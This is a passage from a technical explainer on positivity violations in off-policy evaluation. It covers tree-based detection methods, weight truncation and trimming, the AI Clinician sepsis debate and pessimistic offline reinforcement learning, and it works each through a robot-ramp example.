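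In version B, suppose the outcome model is the additive one from the previous section, which predicts a score of 0.01 for going fast on a wet ramp. The policy of always going fast then has a value of 0.01 in the artificial world. The weighted estimate is only 0.009, because a tenth of the policy's crossings have no counterpart in the log, so the bootstrap gives a bias of −0.001. This is still a red flag, because the standard error is only about 0.0001. But the policy's real value is 0.005, so the actual bias is +0.004. An engineer who used the bootstrap result to correct the estimate would raise it to 0.01, further from the real value, which is why Porter advises against such corrections.

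### Searching for groups with trees

An engineer who wants to fix a gap needs to know which situations it affects. Danelian, Foucher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of in-sample positivity violations using regression trees*, designed an algorithm called PoRT that lists them. A regression tree divides records into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ramp is wet. It chooses the questions so that the groups differ as much as possible in how often the operator took the action. PoRT has three main settings:

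- α is the smallest group worth reporting, as a share of the log.
- β is the propensity below which a group counts as a violation.
- γ is the largest number of features that may define a group.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit a separate tree for each feature, using that feature alone to predict the action.
2. Report every group that makes up at least a share α of the log and in which the operator took the action, or avoided it, less often than β. Do not divide a reported group any further.
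3. Set aside the features that defined the reported groups, and fit a tree for every pair of the remaining features. Continue with larger combinations until the trees use γ features.

By default, α and β are both 5% and γ is two features. In version A, the first step finds the wet ramps, which make up 10% of the log and have a 1% propensity for going fast.

Danelian and colleagues tried PoRT on four published medical studies. One examined barbiturates, a last-line treatment for high pressure inside the skull, in 1,088 patients with brain injuries. PoRT identified nine groups, and experts judged six of them clinically plausible. These groups included 732 patients who had not received the therapy normally tried before barbiturates, and several overlapping groups of patients without high skull pressure. Excluding the groups with structural violations, whose patients were never candidates for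 the drug, left 173 of the 1,088 patients and lowered the odds ratio for death from 2.2 to 1.9.

PoRT's output is easy to read but sensitive to the settings. Patients without high skull pressure received barbiturates 5.1% of the time, so PoRT reported them only in combination with other features. With β at 1%, PoRT no longer reported the groups it had found in two kidney transplant studies. It also does not distinguish structural gaps from practical ones.

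Limiting groups to two features keeps the list short but can hide a gap. Suppose an operator never goes fast when a ramp is wet and steep and the robot is heavily loaded, but goes fast half the time otherwise. If each condition holds independently in half of all crossings, the dangerous combination makes up an eighth of the log. Any group defined by two of the conditions still has a 25% propensity for going fast, so PoRT doesn't detect the gap. Searching larger combinations soon requires much more computation, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs but 19,600 triples.

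### Following a rule over time

Support can also run out partway through a series of choices. Chatton, Schomaker and colleagues extended PoRT to this case in *Is checking for sequential positivity violations getting you down?* (2024). Their algorithm, sPoRT, can search each point in time separately, using the records relevant to the rule under study. It can also pool the time points, which provides more records but assumes that operators chose in the same way throughout.

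They applied sPoRT to the records of 2,352 children with HIV in South Africa, Malawi and Zimbabwe. Under one rule, a child would start antiretroviral drugs once the count of CD4 immune cells fell below 750 or their percentage fell below 25%. At each visit, sPoRT examined the children who had not yet started treatment but should have under the rule. The propensity threshold was 5/(√*n* ln *n*), where *n* is the number of these children. Other researchers had proposed this formula for limiting extreme weights, as the next section explains.

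| Months since enrollment | Children examined | Threshold | Groups reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,060 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1,346 | 1.9% | 0 |
| 6 | 794 | 2.7% | 2 |
| 9 | 565 | 3.3% | 13 |

One group of children had enrolled with a CD4 percentage of at least 30 and then declined quickly. At six months, only 2.3% of them started treatment, below the 2.7% threshold. Chatton and colleagues suggest that doctors may have postponed treatment for children who seemed healthier. A histogram of propensities would not have prompted this kind of explanation.

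These results depend on small counts and on the threshold, though. The group had 43 members, so the 2.3% who started treatment was a single child. If a second child had started treatment, the share would have been 4.7% and sPoRT would not have reported the group. The rise from two groups to thirteen is partly due to the higher threshold, since only seven of the thirteen fell below the 2.7% used at six months. When Chatton and colleagues pooled the time points, they found no violations under any of the rules they studied.

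### Thresholds for averages and for rare harm

Chatton and colleagues also suggest 5/(√*n* ln *n*) as a default for β in PoRT itself. With 10,000 crossings, this gives 5/(100 × 9.21), or 0.54%. The wet ramps have a propensity of 1%, so they would pass, although the original default of 5% flags them. The threshold falls as the log grows and drops below 1% at about 3,700 crossings, when the log would contain around four fast crossings on wet ramps.

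A falling threshold is reasonable for the formula's original purpose, which is to minimize the mean squared error of an average effect. A longer log contains more examples of rare choices, so an average over the whole population can tolerate lower propensities. A safety engineer has a different question, which is how often the robot falls when it goes fast on a wet ramp. By the rule of three, ruling out a fall rate of 1% takes about 300 fast crossings without a fall. With 1,000 wet crossings in the log, the operator would have had to go fast on 30% of them. More generally, if a group has *N* records and the highest acceptable rate of harm is *f*, the propensity must be at least about

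3 / (*f* × *N*).

If this is more than 1, the group is too small to establish safety even if the operator always took the action. Unlike the usual thresholds, this requirement depends on how bad the harm is, through *f*.

The minimum group size raises a similar problem, because rare situations can account for most of the harm. Chatton and colleagues justify the minimum by noting that violations in very small groups may not affect an estimate that smooths over the whole population. But if wet ramps made up 4% of the log instead of 10%, PoRT with α at 5% would not report them, even if the robot had never gone fast on one. Lowering α helps but produces more groups to review. When Danelian and colleagues lowered it to 1%, the number of reported groups rose from two to fourteen in one transplant study and from none to four in another.

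### How often researchers check

Many studies do not report checking for support. Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 studies, published up to March 2023, that used intensive-care records to estimate the effects of treatments that change over time. Positivity was not mentioned in 54 of them (68%), mentioned but not checked in five (6%), and reported as checked in 20 (25%). The review counted looking at the distribution of the weights as a check, so some of those 20 studies may have missed a complete absence of support. By comparison, 32% of the studies did not mention the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

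Of the 79 studies, the 31 that used reinforcement learning were less likely to discuss such assumptions than those that used epidemiological methods. This is worrying because a learning algorithm searches for its own treatment rule and may find one that doctors hardly ever followed, whereas an epidemiologist usually specifies the rules in advance and can choose ones that resemble normal practice.

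### Many features and continuous actions

Adding features to a log makes overlap harder to achieve. Hofstede gives the example of a study of a social benefit program that records seven characteristics of each person, such as income group, age group and type of home, each with two to five categories. There are 4,320 possible combinations, so observing just one person with the program and one without it for each combination would take 8,640 people.

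Overlap can be poor even without empty cells, because the features in a good log are often the ones the operator used to decide. Suppose the operator is equally likely to go fast or slow on an ordinary ramp, and each of ten warning signs, such as a puddle or a nearby pedestrian, halves the odds of going fast. If all ten are present, the odds of going fast are 1 to 1,024. A log that recorded none of the signs would seem to have good overlap but would understate the danger, like the log that recorded barely damp ramps as wet. Recording more of what the operator saw removes this bias and exposes the lack of overlap. With a full camera image, one might predict the operator's choice almost perfectly, and propensities would then be close to 0 or 1 nearly everywhere. Epidemiologists sometimes leave out a feature that strongly affects the choice but barely affects the outcome, though this is rarely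 an option for signs of danger, which usually affect the outcome too.

Continuous actions need a different approach, because a log can never contain every possible speed or dose. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) measures support by counting nearby records. For each recorded situation, the method determines the action the target policy would take. It then adds up all the records in the log, weighting each between 0 and 1 according to how close it is to that situation and action. The total is the number of effective data points.

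The user has to decide how quickly a record loses value with distance. Suppose a log contains 1,000 crossings of similar wet ramps at 0.5 meters per second, and a record counts for half if its speed differs by 0.1. With the bell-shaped curve that Ring and Schomaker recommend, the log provides 500 effective data points for a speed of 0.6 but only about two for a speed of 0.8. Unlike the weights in version B, this method gives a warning when the log has no records of what the policy would do.

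The method assumes that nearby records are informative. Ring and Schomaker point out that someone 1.81 meters tall is a good guide to how height affects the job prospects of someone 1.80 meters tall, but a poor guide to whether that person can walk through a 1.80-meter door without bending. Wheels may also begin to slip abruptly at a certain speed, in which case records from slightly lower speeds would be a poor guide. In logs with many features, few records are close in every respect, and the method can become too pessimistic.

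### States that never appear

All of these methods start from the situations in the log. The bootstrap draws from them, the trees divide them into groups, and Ring and Schomaker's method changes the actions but keeps the situations. So none of the results will include an icy ramp that the robot never encountered, or the sideways slide that might follow a fast crossing on a wet ramp.

The length of the log limits how common a missing situation can be. If the 10,000 crossings are a random sample of those to come, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that any particular kind of ramp missing from the log will appear in at most about 0.03% of future crossings. At that rate, a fleet would still encounter it about 300 times in a million crossings. The bound does not cover states that the new policy would cause, such as the slide, because their frequency under the old policy does not show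 how often they would occur under the new one.

It is easier to test a specific state that someone has already thought of. Hofstede describes a method that draws the smallest convex shape containing all the recorded situations and checks whether the state lies outside it. Danelian and colleagues note that this approach misses gaps inside the shape. If the log contained level ramps and steep ones but nothing in between, a moderate slope would count as covered. An icy ramp might lie outside the shape if the log recorded temperature. But if the robot's only relevant sensor distinguished wet from dry, the icy ramp could register as an ordinary dry one, and the log supports going fast on dry ramps.

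## What do reweighting and trimming the log achieve?

An engineer may need to estimate how a new policy would perform even when the log has weak support for it. The usual remedies are to give the few relevant records more weight, limit that weight, or leave out the situations with weak support. All of them can make the estimate more stable, but some do so by changing which policy or situations it applies to.

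### The weighted estimate

Inverse-propensity estimation uses the weighted average of recorded rewards from the first section. With *n* records, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) *r*ᵢ.

To see why this is right on average, consider a single record. Situation *s* occurs with probability *p*(*s*), and the behavior policy then takes action *a* with probability β(*a* | *s*). Summing over all pairs of *s* and *a*, the record's expected contribution is

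Σ *p*(*s*) β(*a* | *s*) × [π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*)] × *r*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) *r*(*s*, *a*).

The propensity β cancels, which leaves the value of the target policy. This holds if the propensities are correct and the log records everything that guided the operator's choice.

The cancellation fails for any pair with a propensity of zero. Such a pair never enters the log, so it adds nothing to the estimate, as if its reward were zero. For a signal that measures harm, zero means no harm. In version B of the ramp log, the weighted estimate of the always-fast robot's fall rate is 0%, while the weighted estimate of its rate of safe crossings is 90%, because the other 10% of ramps are wet. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, a variant called weighted importance sampling, raises the estimated rate of safe crossings to 100%, which is correct only for dry ramps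 and no longer shows that the wet ramps are missing.

In version A overlap holds, so the estimate is unbiased, but no single log gives an estimate close to the true fall rate of 0.5%. Each recorded fall has a weight of 100, so it adds 100/10,000, or 1 percentage point, to the estimate. About 60% of logs give an estimate of 0%, 32% give 1%, and the rest give 2% or more.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model of the rewards. It starts from the model's predictions for the target policy and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors on recorded actions. When overlap holds, it is enough for either the propensities or the model to be correct. The weights can't correct the model's errors on unsupported actions, because the log doesn't contain those actions, and *DOLCE* traces the remaining bias to these errors. The additive model from earlier predicts an average score of 0.01 for going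 fast on any ramp, wet or dry, so in version B the doubly robust estimate of the always-fast robot's average score is also 0.01. The true average is 0.005, because going fast on a wet ramp scores −0.04 on average.

*DOLCE* proposes calculating the weights from an earlier situation instead of the current one. The log contains fast crossings of ramps that were wet an hour earlier but had since dried. The method requires the reward model's error to be the same whether or not the ramp is currently wet. The additive model doesn't meet this condition, because it correctly predicts the score for going fast on a dry ramp but overestimates it by 0.05 on a wet one.

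### Weights over many steps

When a policy makes a series of choices, each run needs a single weight. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels, which leaves

*W* = Π π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / β(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

The analyst therefore doesn't need a model of the environment, but the weights of the individual decisions in a trip multiply. In version A, the robot goes fast on all three ramps in one out of a million trips over three wet ramps, and that trip gets a weight of 100³, or one million.

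The average weight is 1 for runs of any length, but the variance can grow exponentially with length. Suppose the steps are independent and the average squared weight at each step is *m*. Over *T* steps, the average squared weight is *m*ᵀ, so the variance is *m*ᵀ − 1. If the target policy always takes an action that the operator took half the time, *m* is 2. After 20 steps the variance is over a million, and a log of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of containing one that follows the target policy throughout. Some estimators weight each reward only by the choices made up to that point, because later choices cannot affect it. This reduces the variance for early rewards but not for an outcome such as survival, which comes at the end.

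A log can contain too little data on some sequences of actions even if the actions were chosen at random. In *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, Kennedy (2017) considers a trial that randomizes a yes-or-no treatment at ten points in time. The trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99% chance of including every possible sequence of treatments. With that many patients, each sequence would still have only about twelve on average, too few to rule out a 20% risk of harm.

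### Capping large weights

Truncation replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. With a cap of 20 in version A, each recorded fall adds 0.2% to the estimated fall rate instead of 1%, and the expected estimate drops from 0.5% to 0.1%. The lower figure is the correct fall rate for a different robot, one that goes fast on every dry ramp but on only one wet ramp in five. That fraction is the capped weight of 20 times the propensity of 0.01, or 0.2.

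Root mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy that combines bias with chance variation, is a poor guide when the purpose is to detect a rare danger, because it counts an underestimate as no worse than an equally large overestimate. For the fall rate, the cap lowers this error from 0.69 to 0.42 percentage points. The error is smallest with a cap of about 34, which removes about two-thirds of the hazard from the estimate. Reporting a fall rate of 0% without looking at the log would give an error of 0.5 points, which is also lower than the unbiased estimate's 0.69.

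Analysts often set the cap at a percentile of the weights, such as the 99th. In version A, wet ramps account for only 0.2% of the fast crossings, so the 99th percentile is the dry-ramp weight of 2. Capping the weights at 2 changes only ten of them but lowers the expected fall rate by 98%, to 0.01%.

The lower limit for propensities that Gruber and colleagues proposed, 5/(√*n* ln *n*) from the previous section, falls as the log grows, so the bias from truncation eventually fades if overlap holds. With 10,000 crossings, the limit allows weights up to 184 and does not change the weights of 100. In a log of 1,000 crossings with the same proportions, it allows weights only up to 44, and the expected fall rate drops to 0.22%. The limit makes no difference in version B, which has no fast crossings on wet ramps to weight.

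Truncation can be useful when the large weights come from a poor propensity model. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011) simulated this case in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, where they call truncation "trimming". They generated 1,000 data sets of 500 people for each of three scenarios, with ten background variables and a true treatment effect of −0.4. In the most complex scenario, where a simple logistic regression misspecified the propensities, capping the weights at the 87th percentile reduced the estimate's bias from 30.3% to 6.5% and its standard error from 0.102 to 0.080. Caps below the best level substantially increased the bias.

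Truncation did not help boosted regression trees, a more flexible way to estimate propensities, in any scenario. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend improving the propensity model before relying on truncation. Unlike the ramp, their simulations also favor truncation because the treatment had the same effect on everyone. There was no effect confined to an unusual group that truncation could hide by reducing the group's influence.

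Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated a case closer to a safety log. At regular check-ups, doctors decided whether to start simulated HIV patients on a treatment that then continued. In one scenario, 90% of patients always started treatment if their CD4 count was below 400, so few patients with low counts went untreated. The table gives results from 1,000 data sets of 500 patients for the coefficient most directly related to treatment. Its true value is −1.5, and negative values mean a lower risk of death.

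| Weights truncated at | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | −1.82 | −0.32 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 1.23 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Mild truncation helped, but heavier truncation removed most of the treatment's apparent benefit while producing the smallest standard error. The few untreated patients with low counts provided much of the information about what happens without treatment. Truncation reduced their weights, so going untreated looked safer than it was. The true risk of death in the first interval without treatment was 4.7%, but the average coefficient under the heaviest truncation in the table corresponds to 1.3%. In scenarios with severe violations, never treating even appeared to give better survival than always treating, and truncation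 made this reversal more pronounced.

More data does not remove the bias caused by a fixed cap on the weights. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* found that light truncation never reduced efficiency in its simulations, but heavier truncation left a bias that persisted in large samples under some conditions, even when the propensity model was otherwise correct.

### Dropping situations with weak support

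Trimming removes whole records instead of reducing their weights. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) derive a rule that keeps only the records from the part of the population where the data allow the most precise comparison of two actions.

If outcomes vary equally in all situations, a situation with propensity *e* adds to the variance in proportion to *k* = 1/(*e*(1 − *e*)), which is 4 for dry ramps and 101 for wet ones. Let *q* be the share of the records that the analyst keeps and *K* the average of *k* over them. The variance of the comparison is then proportional to *K*/*q*. Adding a small batch of records raises *q*, which lowers the variance, but may also raise *K*. The batch lowers the variance overall only if its *k* is less than 2*K*.

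*K*/*q* is 13.7 for the whole of version A and 4/0.9, or 4.4, for the dry ramps alone, so dropping the wet ramps cuts the variance by two-thirds. The exact cutoff here is a propensity of 0.146. Crump and colleagues found that dropping observations with propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9 is close to optimal for a wide range of distributions, and this became a popular rule of thumb. On the ramp, the rule removes all 1,000 wet crossings, and the estimated fall rate for always going fast is 0%.

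The equal-variance assumption is badly wrong here, because falls happen only on the wet ramps. Crump and colleagues defend it by arguing that outcome variances rarely differ by an order of magnitude in applications, but propensities often differ a great deal. Rare harm is an exception. The rule also deliberately ignores outcomes, so that analysts can't choose a sample that gives the result they want. It could therefore discard a wet ramp even if the log recorded a fall there.

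Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky object that the results can be sensitive to the cutoff and that a cutoff of 0.1 can remove most of a sample. In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016), they propose overlap weights, which replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. Each record's weight is the probability that the operator would have taken the other action, so a fast crossing has weight 1 − *e* and a slow one has weight *e*. No weight can exceed 1, and situations count most when the operator was equally likely to choose either action. In version A, the weighting reduces the wet ramps' share from 10% to 0.4%, and the expected fall rate for going fast is 0.02%.

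Narrowing the population is sensible when nobody intends to use the action outside it. Li and colleagues note that it is rarely conceivable to switch every patient to a drug that doctors know harms some of them. The useful comparison then covers the kinds of patients to whom doctors already give sometimes one treatment and sometimes the other. Likewise, if the robot's controller will continue to forbid going fast on wet ramps, an engineer only needs to know what happens when the robot goes fast on dry ones. The trimmed estimate of 0% is correct for that purpose, but using it to justify removing the controller would be dangerous.

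A safety engineer can trim a log if the deployed system is held to the same boundary. The system can apply this boundary because, as Crump and colleagues point out, the recorded features determine whether an individual belongs to the trimmed population. However, a propensity cutoff may be hard to turn into a rule that an operator can understand, and the boundary depends on the propensity model being right.

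Crump and colleagues also suggest trimming to find out whether a treatment harms or benefits at least some group. Finding harm in the well-supported group would show that the treatment harms some people, but if none is found, it could still harm people outside that group. They recommend reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the original. In a well-known data set on job training, their method keeps only 312 of 2,675 people, because most of the comparison group had little in common with the trainees. A reader who saw only the more precise trimmed estimate would not know that it left out 88% of the sample.

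### Small changes to the recorded behavior

Another option is to keep all the situations and ask about a less ambitious policy. Kennedy proposes incremental interventions, which multiply the odds of an action by a chosen number δ. An action with propensity *e* then has the new probability

δ*e* / (δ*e* + 1 − *e*).

With δ = 1.5, the probability of going fast rises from 50% to 60% on dry ramps and from 1% to 1.5% on wet ones. In version B it stays at zero on wet ramps, so the new policy never takes an action there that the log lacks. The weight at a single step can't exceed 1.5. Weights still multiply over a sequence, but their variance grows more slowly. If the original propensity is 0.5 at each of 20 steps, the variance of the product is about 1.2, compared with more than a million for a policy that always takes the action.

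The method estimates the effect of going fast slightly more often in situations where the operator sometimes already did. Kennedy acknowledges that such results are often more descriptive than prescriptive. Raising δ moves the policy toward always going fast but brings the large weights back. In version A, δ would have to be 99 to make the robot go fast on half the wet ramps, and each fast crossing of a wet ramp would then have a weight of 50. In the 60% of version A logs without a fall, the estimated fall rate is zero for every δ, because even small weights cannot make up for the missing falls.

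Wen, Marcus and Young (2023) note in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* that Kennedy's odds shift guarantees overlap, but their own gradual change does not guarantee it for patients with an indication for treatment. They study drugs that prevent HIV infection, and their intervention multiplies such a patient's probability of not starting the drugs by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.9 and nobody in a group of these patients starts the drugs in the log, the new policy starts them for 10% of the group, and the log contains no evidence about the result.

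For continuous actions, analysts can use modified treatment policies, which change each recorded action by a rule. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that raises a dose by a fixed amount unless that would exceed the highest dose possible for such a patient. If a controller limited the robot to 0.5 meters per second on wet ramps, an engineer could study the effect of adding 0.1 to every speed up to 0.4 and leaving higher speeds unchanged. The estimate would not depend on what happens above 0.5, so the engineer could not use it to justify raising the limit.

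The table applies these methods to version A, where the fall rate for always going fast is 0.5%.

| Method | Expected fall rate | Where this is the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 0.5% | Fast on every ramp |
| Cap at 20 | 0.1% | Fast on every dry ramp and one wet ramp in five |
| Cap at the 99th percentile | 0.01% | Fast on every dry ramp and one wet ramp in fifty |
| Trim propensities below 0.1 | 0% | Fast on every ramp, with no wet ramps |
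| Overlap weights | 0.02% | Fast on every ramp, with 0.4% of ramps wet |
| Multiply the odds by 1.5 | 0.0075% | Fast on 60% of dry ramps and 1.5% of wet ones |

### The AI Clinician

Researchers argued over these problems after the AI Clinician was published in 2018. This program learned to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) describes its construction. The developers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours and a reward of 100 if the patient survived or −100 if the patient died. They trained 500 policies on different splits of the data and kept the one with the best test result. Picking the highest of 500 noisy estimates tends to favor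 a policy that was lucky in the test. The developers also tested the policy on records from other hospitals, but a second log does not help evaluate treatments that doctors avoided in both.

The main objection was that few patients had received the treatment a learned policy would have recommended. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that importance weighting in effect selects the patients whose treatment matched the policy. It concludes that the whole family of methods is unreliable for sepsis. The sepsis study mentioned earlier had the same problem, with an effective sample size of a few dozen patients.

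In 2019, Jeter and colleagues reported that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), explaining that the estimate for this policy discards every patient who received either treatment, so it describes only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's result did not have this bias, because the system recommended higher vasopressor doses on average than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a small part of the data and a different model.

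The explanation is convincing, but it means that the evaluation method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. The same thing happens with Version B of the ramp log when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights, because the dry ramps then stand in for the missing wet ones. A policy that recommends more drugs avoids this error, but the few patients whose treatment matches it may still be unusual in other ways. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) raised the same problem with withholding treatment from critical patients and used no statistical off-policy evaluation.

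Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that they had limited the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. This limit is a sensible precaution for a single decision, but patient records averaged about 14 decisions each. Doctors would have to choose the recommended action about 72% of the time at each step for even 1% of patients to receive the recommended treatment throughout.

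As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues used their model of the disease to simulate patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. The match supports the model where the log has plenty of data, but it does not test what happens when treatment differs from what doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that off-policy evaluation was very difficult and said that the program needed prospective testing before use.

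Rare treatments can also look attractive during training. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a 2019 critique of how this happens with severely ill patients. Their usual treatments have consistently low rewards because many of them die, whereas a rare treatment may have a high estimated value based on a few lucky cases. The ten fast crossings in version A mislead a learner in the same way.

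One response is to let the learned policy act only where doctors' choices vary. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) tested a combined policy that followed the doctors for patients with low or high severity and the learned policy for those in between. Two weighted estimators gave the combined policy values of 12.1 and 12.8, compared with 10.2 and 9.87 for following doctors throughout. A third, model-based estimator showed almost no difference (9.35 against 9.36). The apparent benefit therefore depends on the estimator, but the combined policy at least stays close to what doctors do where their choices vary little.

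Multiplied weights remain a problem in later evaluations. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) capped the weight of each patient's record at 10¹⁰, a limit so high that a single patient could dominate the estimate. The length of a time step also matters, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines that choice. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions or 72 hourly ones. If each of a doctor's decisions independently had a 90% chance of matching a policy, 15% of patients would match it throughout with four-hour steps, but only 0.05% with hourly steps. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged from one hour to the next.

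*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports agreement with clinicians alongside measures of policy quality and safety, because the developers could not test the policy on live patients. High agreement means that the log contains more relevant evidence, but it doesn't show that the policy benefits patients, since a program that copied doctors exactly would agree with them perfectly without improving treatment.

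A hospital would also be unlikely to let such a program treat patients on its own. Doctors would see its advice first, so the policy that determines treatment would be their response to that advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) study how AI advice indirectly influences sepsis treatment decisions. A log from before the program's introduction contains no examples of doctors responding to its advice, so even a perfect estimate for the program's own policy would not give the effect of introducing the program.

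## How does pessimism choose when the data run out?

Weighting, truncation and trimming help estimate how a given policy would perform. A learning program also has to choose a policy, and with most version A logs, picking the one with the highest estimate leads it to go fast on wet ramps. Pessimistic methods score each action by a cautious bound on its value, so an action with few records needs a much better average to be chosen.

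### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The simplest pessimistic method compares the actions available in each situation:

1. Average the recorded rewards for each action to get an estimate, r̂(*s*, *a*).
2. Subtract a penalty *b*(*s*, *a*) that shrinks as the number of records, *N*(*s*, *a*), grows.
3. Choose the action with the highest r̂ − *b*, its lower confidence bound.

The penalty usually comes from a confidence interval. On the ramp, the best and worst outcomes of any action differ by 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from the true mean, then gives a one-sided 95% penalty of

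*b* = √(ln 20 / 2*N*) ≈ 1.22/√*N*.

The table applies this penalty to logs without falls. An action with no records gets the lowest possible score, −0.99.

| Ramp and speed | Average | Penalty, version A | Lower bound, version A | Lower bound, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, fast | 0.01 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Dry, slow | 0 | 0.018 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Wet, fast | 0.01 (no records in B) | 0.387 | −0.377 | −0.99 |
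| Wet, slow | 0 | 0.039 | −0.039 | −0.039 |

In both versions, the robot goes fast on dry ramps and slow on wet ones, which is the best policy. A fall among the ten fast crossings would lower their bound further, so the rule picks slow on wet ramps for every log from version A.

The rule limits how much the learner can lose, provided no average is off by more than its penalty. The chosen action is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the best action, *a*\*. That bound is at most two penalties below the best action's true value, so the learner loses at most 2*b*(*s*, *a*\*). Jiang and Xie note that a pessimistic learner's loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best option, while the loss of a learner that relies on averages depends on the worst error among all the options.

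### Worst case or least regret

Going slow in version B is the right choice in the worst case, but it does not minimize worst-case regret. The difference is small on the ramp, where the regret-minimizing rule from the two-worlds proof lowers worst-case regret only from 0.01 to 0.0099. It would be larger if going fast could gain as much as it could lose. Minimizing worst-case regret would then mean going fast half the time, and pessimism would have twice the minimum worst-case regret.

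Worst-case regret does not favor pessimism, even when every option has some records. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied rules that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each option's average, subtract a multiple of it, or use the average alone. All of these rules are minimax optimal, meaning their worst-case regret shrinks at the best possible rate. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do as well as possible on every individual problem. They justify pessimism with a different criterion, which takes into account how hard it is to predict the best option's value from the log. Regret counts more heavily when the log contains plenty of data on that option.

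### How much data pessimism needs

A learner that picks the option with the highest average reward in the log can fail no matter how long the log is. Suppose a steady option always pays 0.9, and a gamble pays 1 on 40% of tries and 0 otherwise. If the log contains only one try of the gamble, there is a 40% chance that it paid 1. In that case the learner prefers the gamble and loses 0.5 per choice on average. Averaged over all possible logs, the expected loss is 0.2 per choice, even with a million records of the steady option. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. For any log length of at least 500 records, there is a problem with two options and rewards between 0 and 1 on which this learner loses nearly 0.3 on average.

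The lower-confidence-bound rule avoids this failure. Let *C* be the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. In a problem with a single situation, the best option makes up at least 1/*C* of the log, so it has at least about *N*/*C* records, and its penalty is at most proportional to √(*C*/*N*). Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the expected loss shrinks at this rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved a matching lower bound. When *C* is at least 2, every method loses at least a constant times √(*C*/*N*) on some problem. On the ramp, *C* is 2 in both versions of the log, so this kind of guarantee is the same whether the log contains ten dangerous crossings or none.

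The rate improves when the operator already acts almost optimally, which brings *C* close to 1. With *S* different situations, at least two, and one choice in each, the expected loss is at most about

√(*S*(*C* − 1)/*N*) + *S*/*N*,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 situations and 10,000 records, this is 0.11 for *C* = 2 but only 0.01 for *C* = 1. Reaching 0.01 with *C* = 2 would take about a million records. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no method can do substantially better. Copying the operator's most common action in each situation is not a reliable substitute. For any *C* between 1 and 2, this method has a loss of at least *C* − 1 on some problem, and more data does not reduce it.

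Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantees concern average losses. An average loss of 0.01 could mean losing 0.01 on every crossing or losing 1 on one crossing in a hundred. The term *S*/*N* in their guarantees comes from situations in which the log never contains the best action.

In tasks with many steps, the algorithm subtracts a penalty at every step. A poorly recorded state then gets a low value, which also lowers the value of the actions that lead to it. The guarantee becomes much weaker, with a loss of up to √(*SC*/((1 − γ)⁵*N*)). For a discount factor γ of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is ten billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues believe a better penalty could reduce the exponent from five to three, which would still give a factor of a million.

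A method for such tasks has to check how often the log reaches a state, as well as how often the operator took an action there. If an operator takes the right action 60% of the time at each of ten steps, every right action is common in its state, but only 0.6% of runs include all ten. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020) shows that methods which check only action probabilities can rely on values from these rare states. The paper's method estimates how often each state-action pair occurs in the log and assigns a value of zero to any pair below a threshold. The resulting policy is nearly as good as the best policy that mostly stays within well-recorded pairs.

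Zero is pessimistic only because Liu and colleagues assume that no policy's value can be negative. On the ramp, a slow crossing scores 0, so giving an unrecorded fast crossing a value of 0 would make it look just as good. The engineer would have to use −0.99 instead. For a cost signal, zero would be the most optimistic value possible.

### Comparing whole policies

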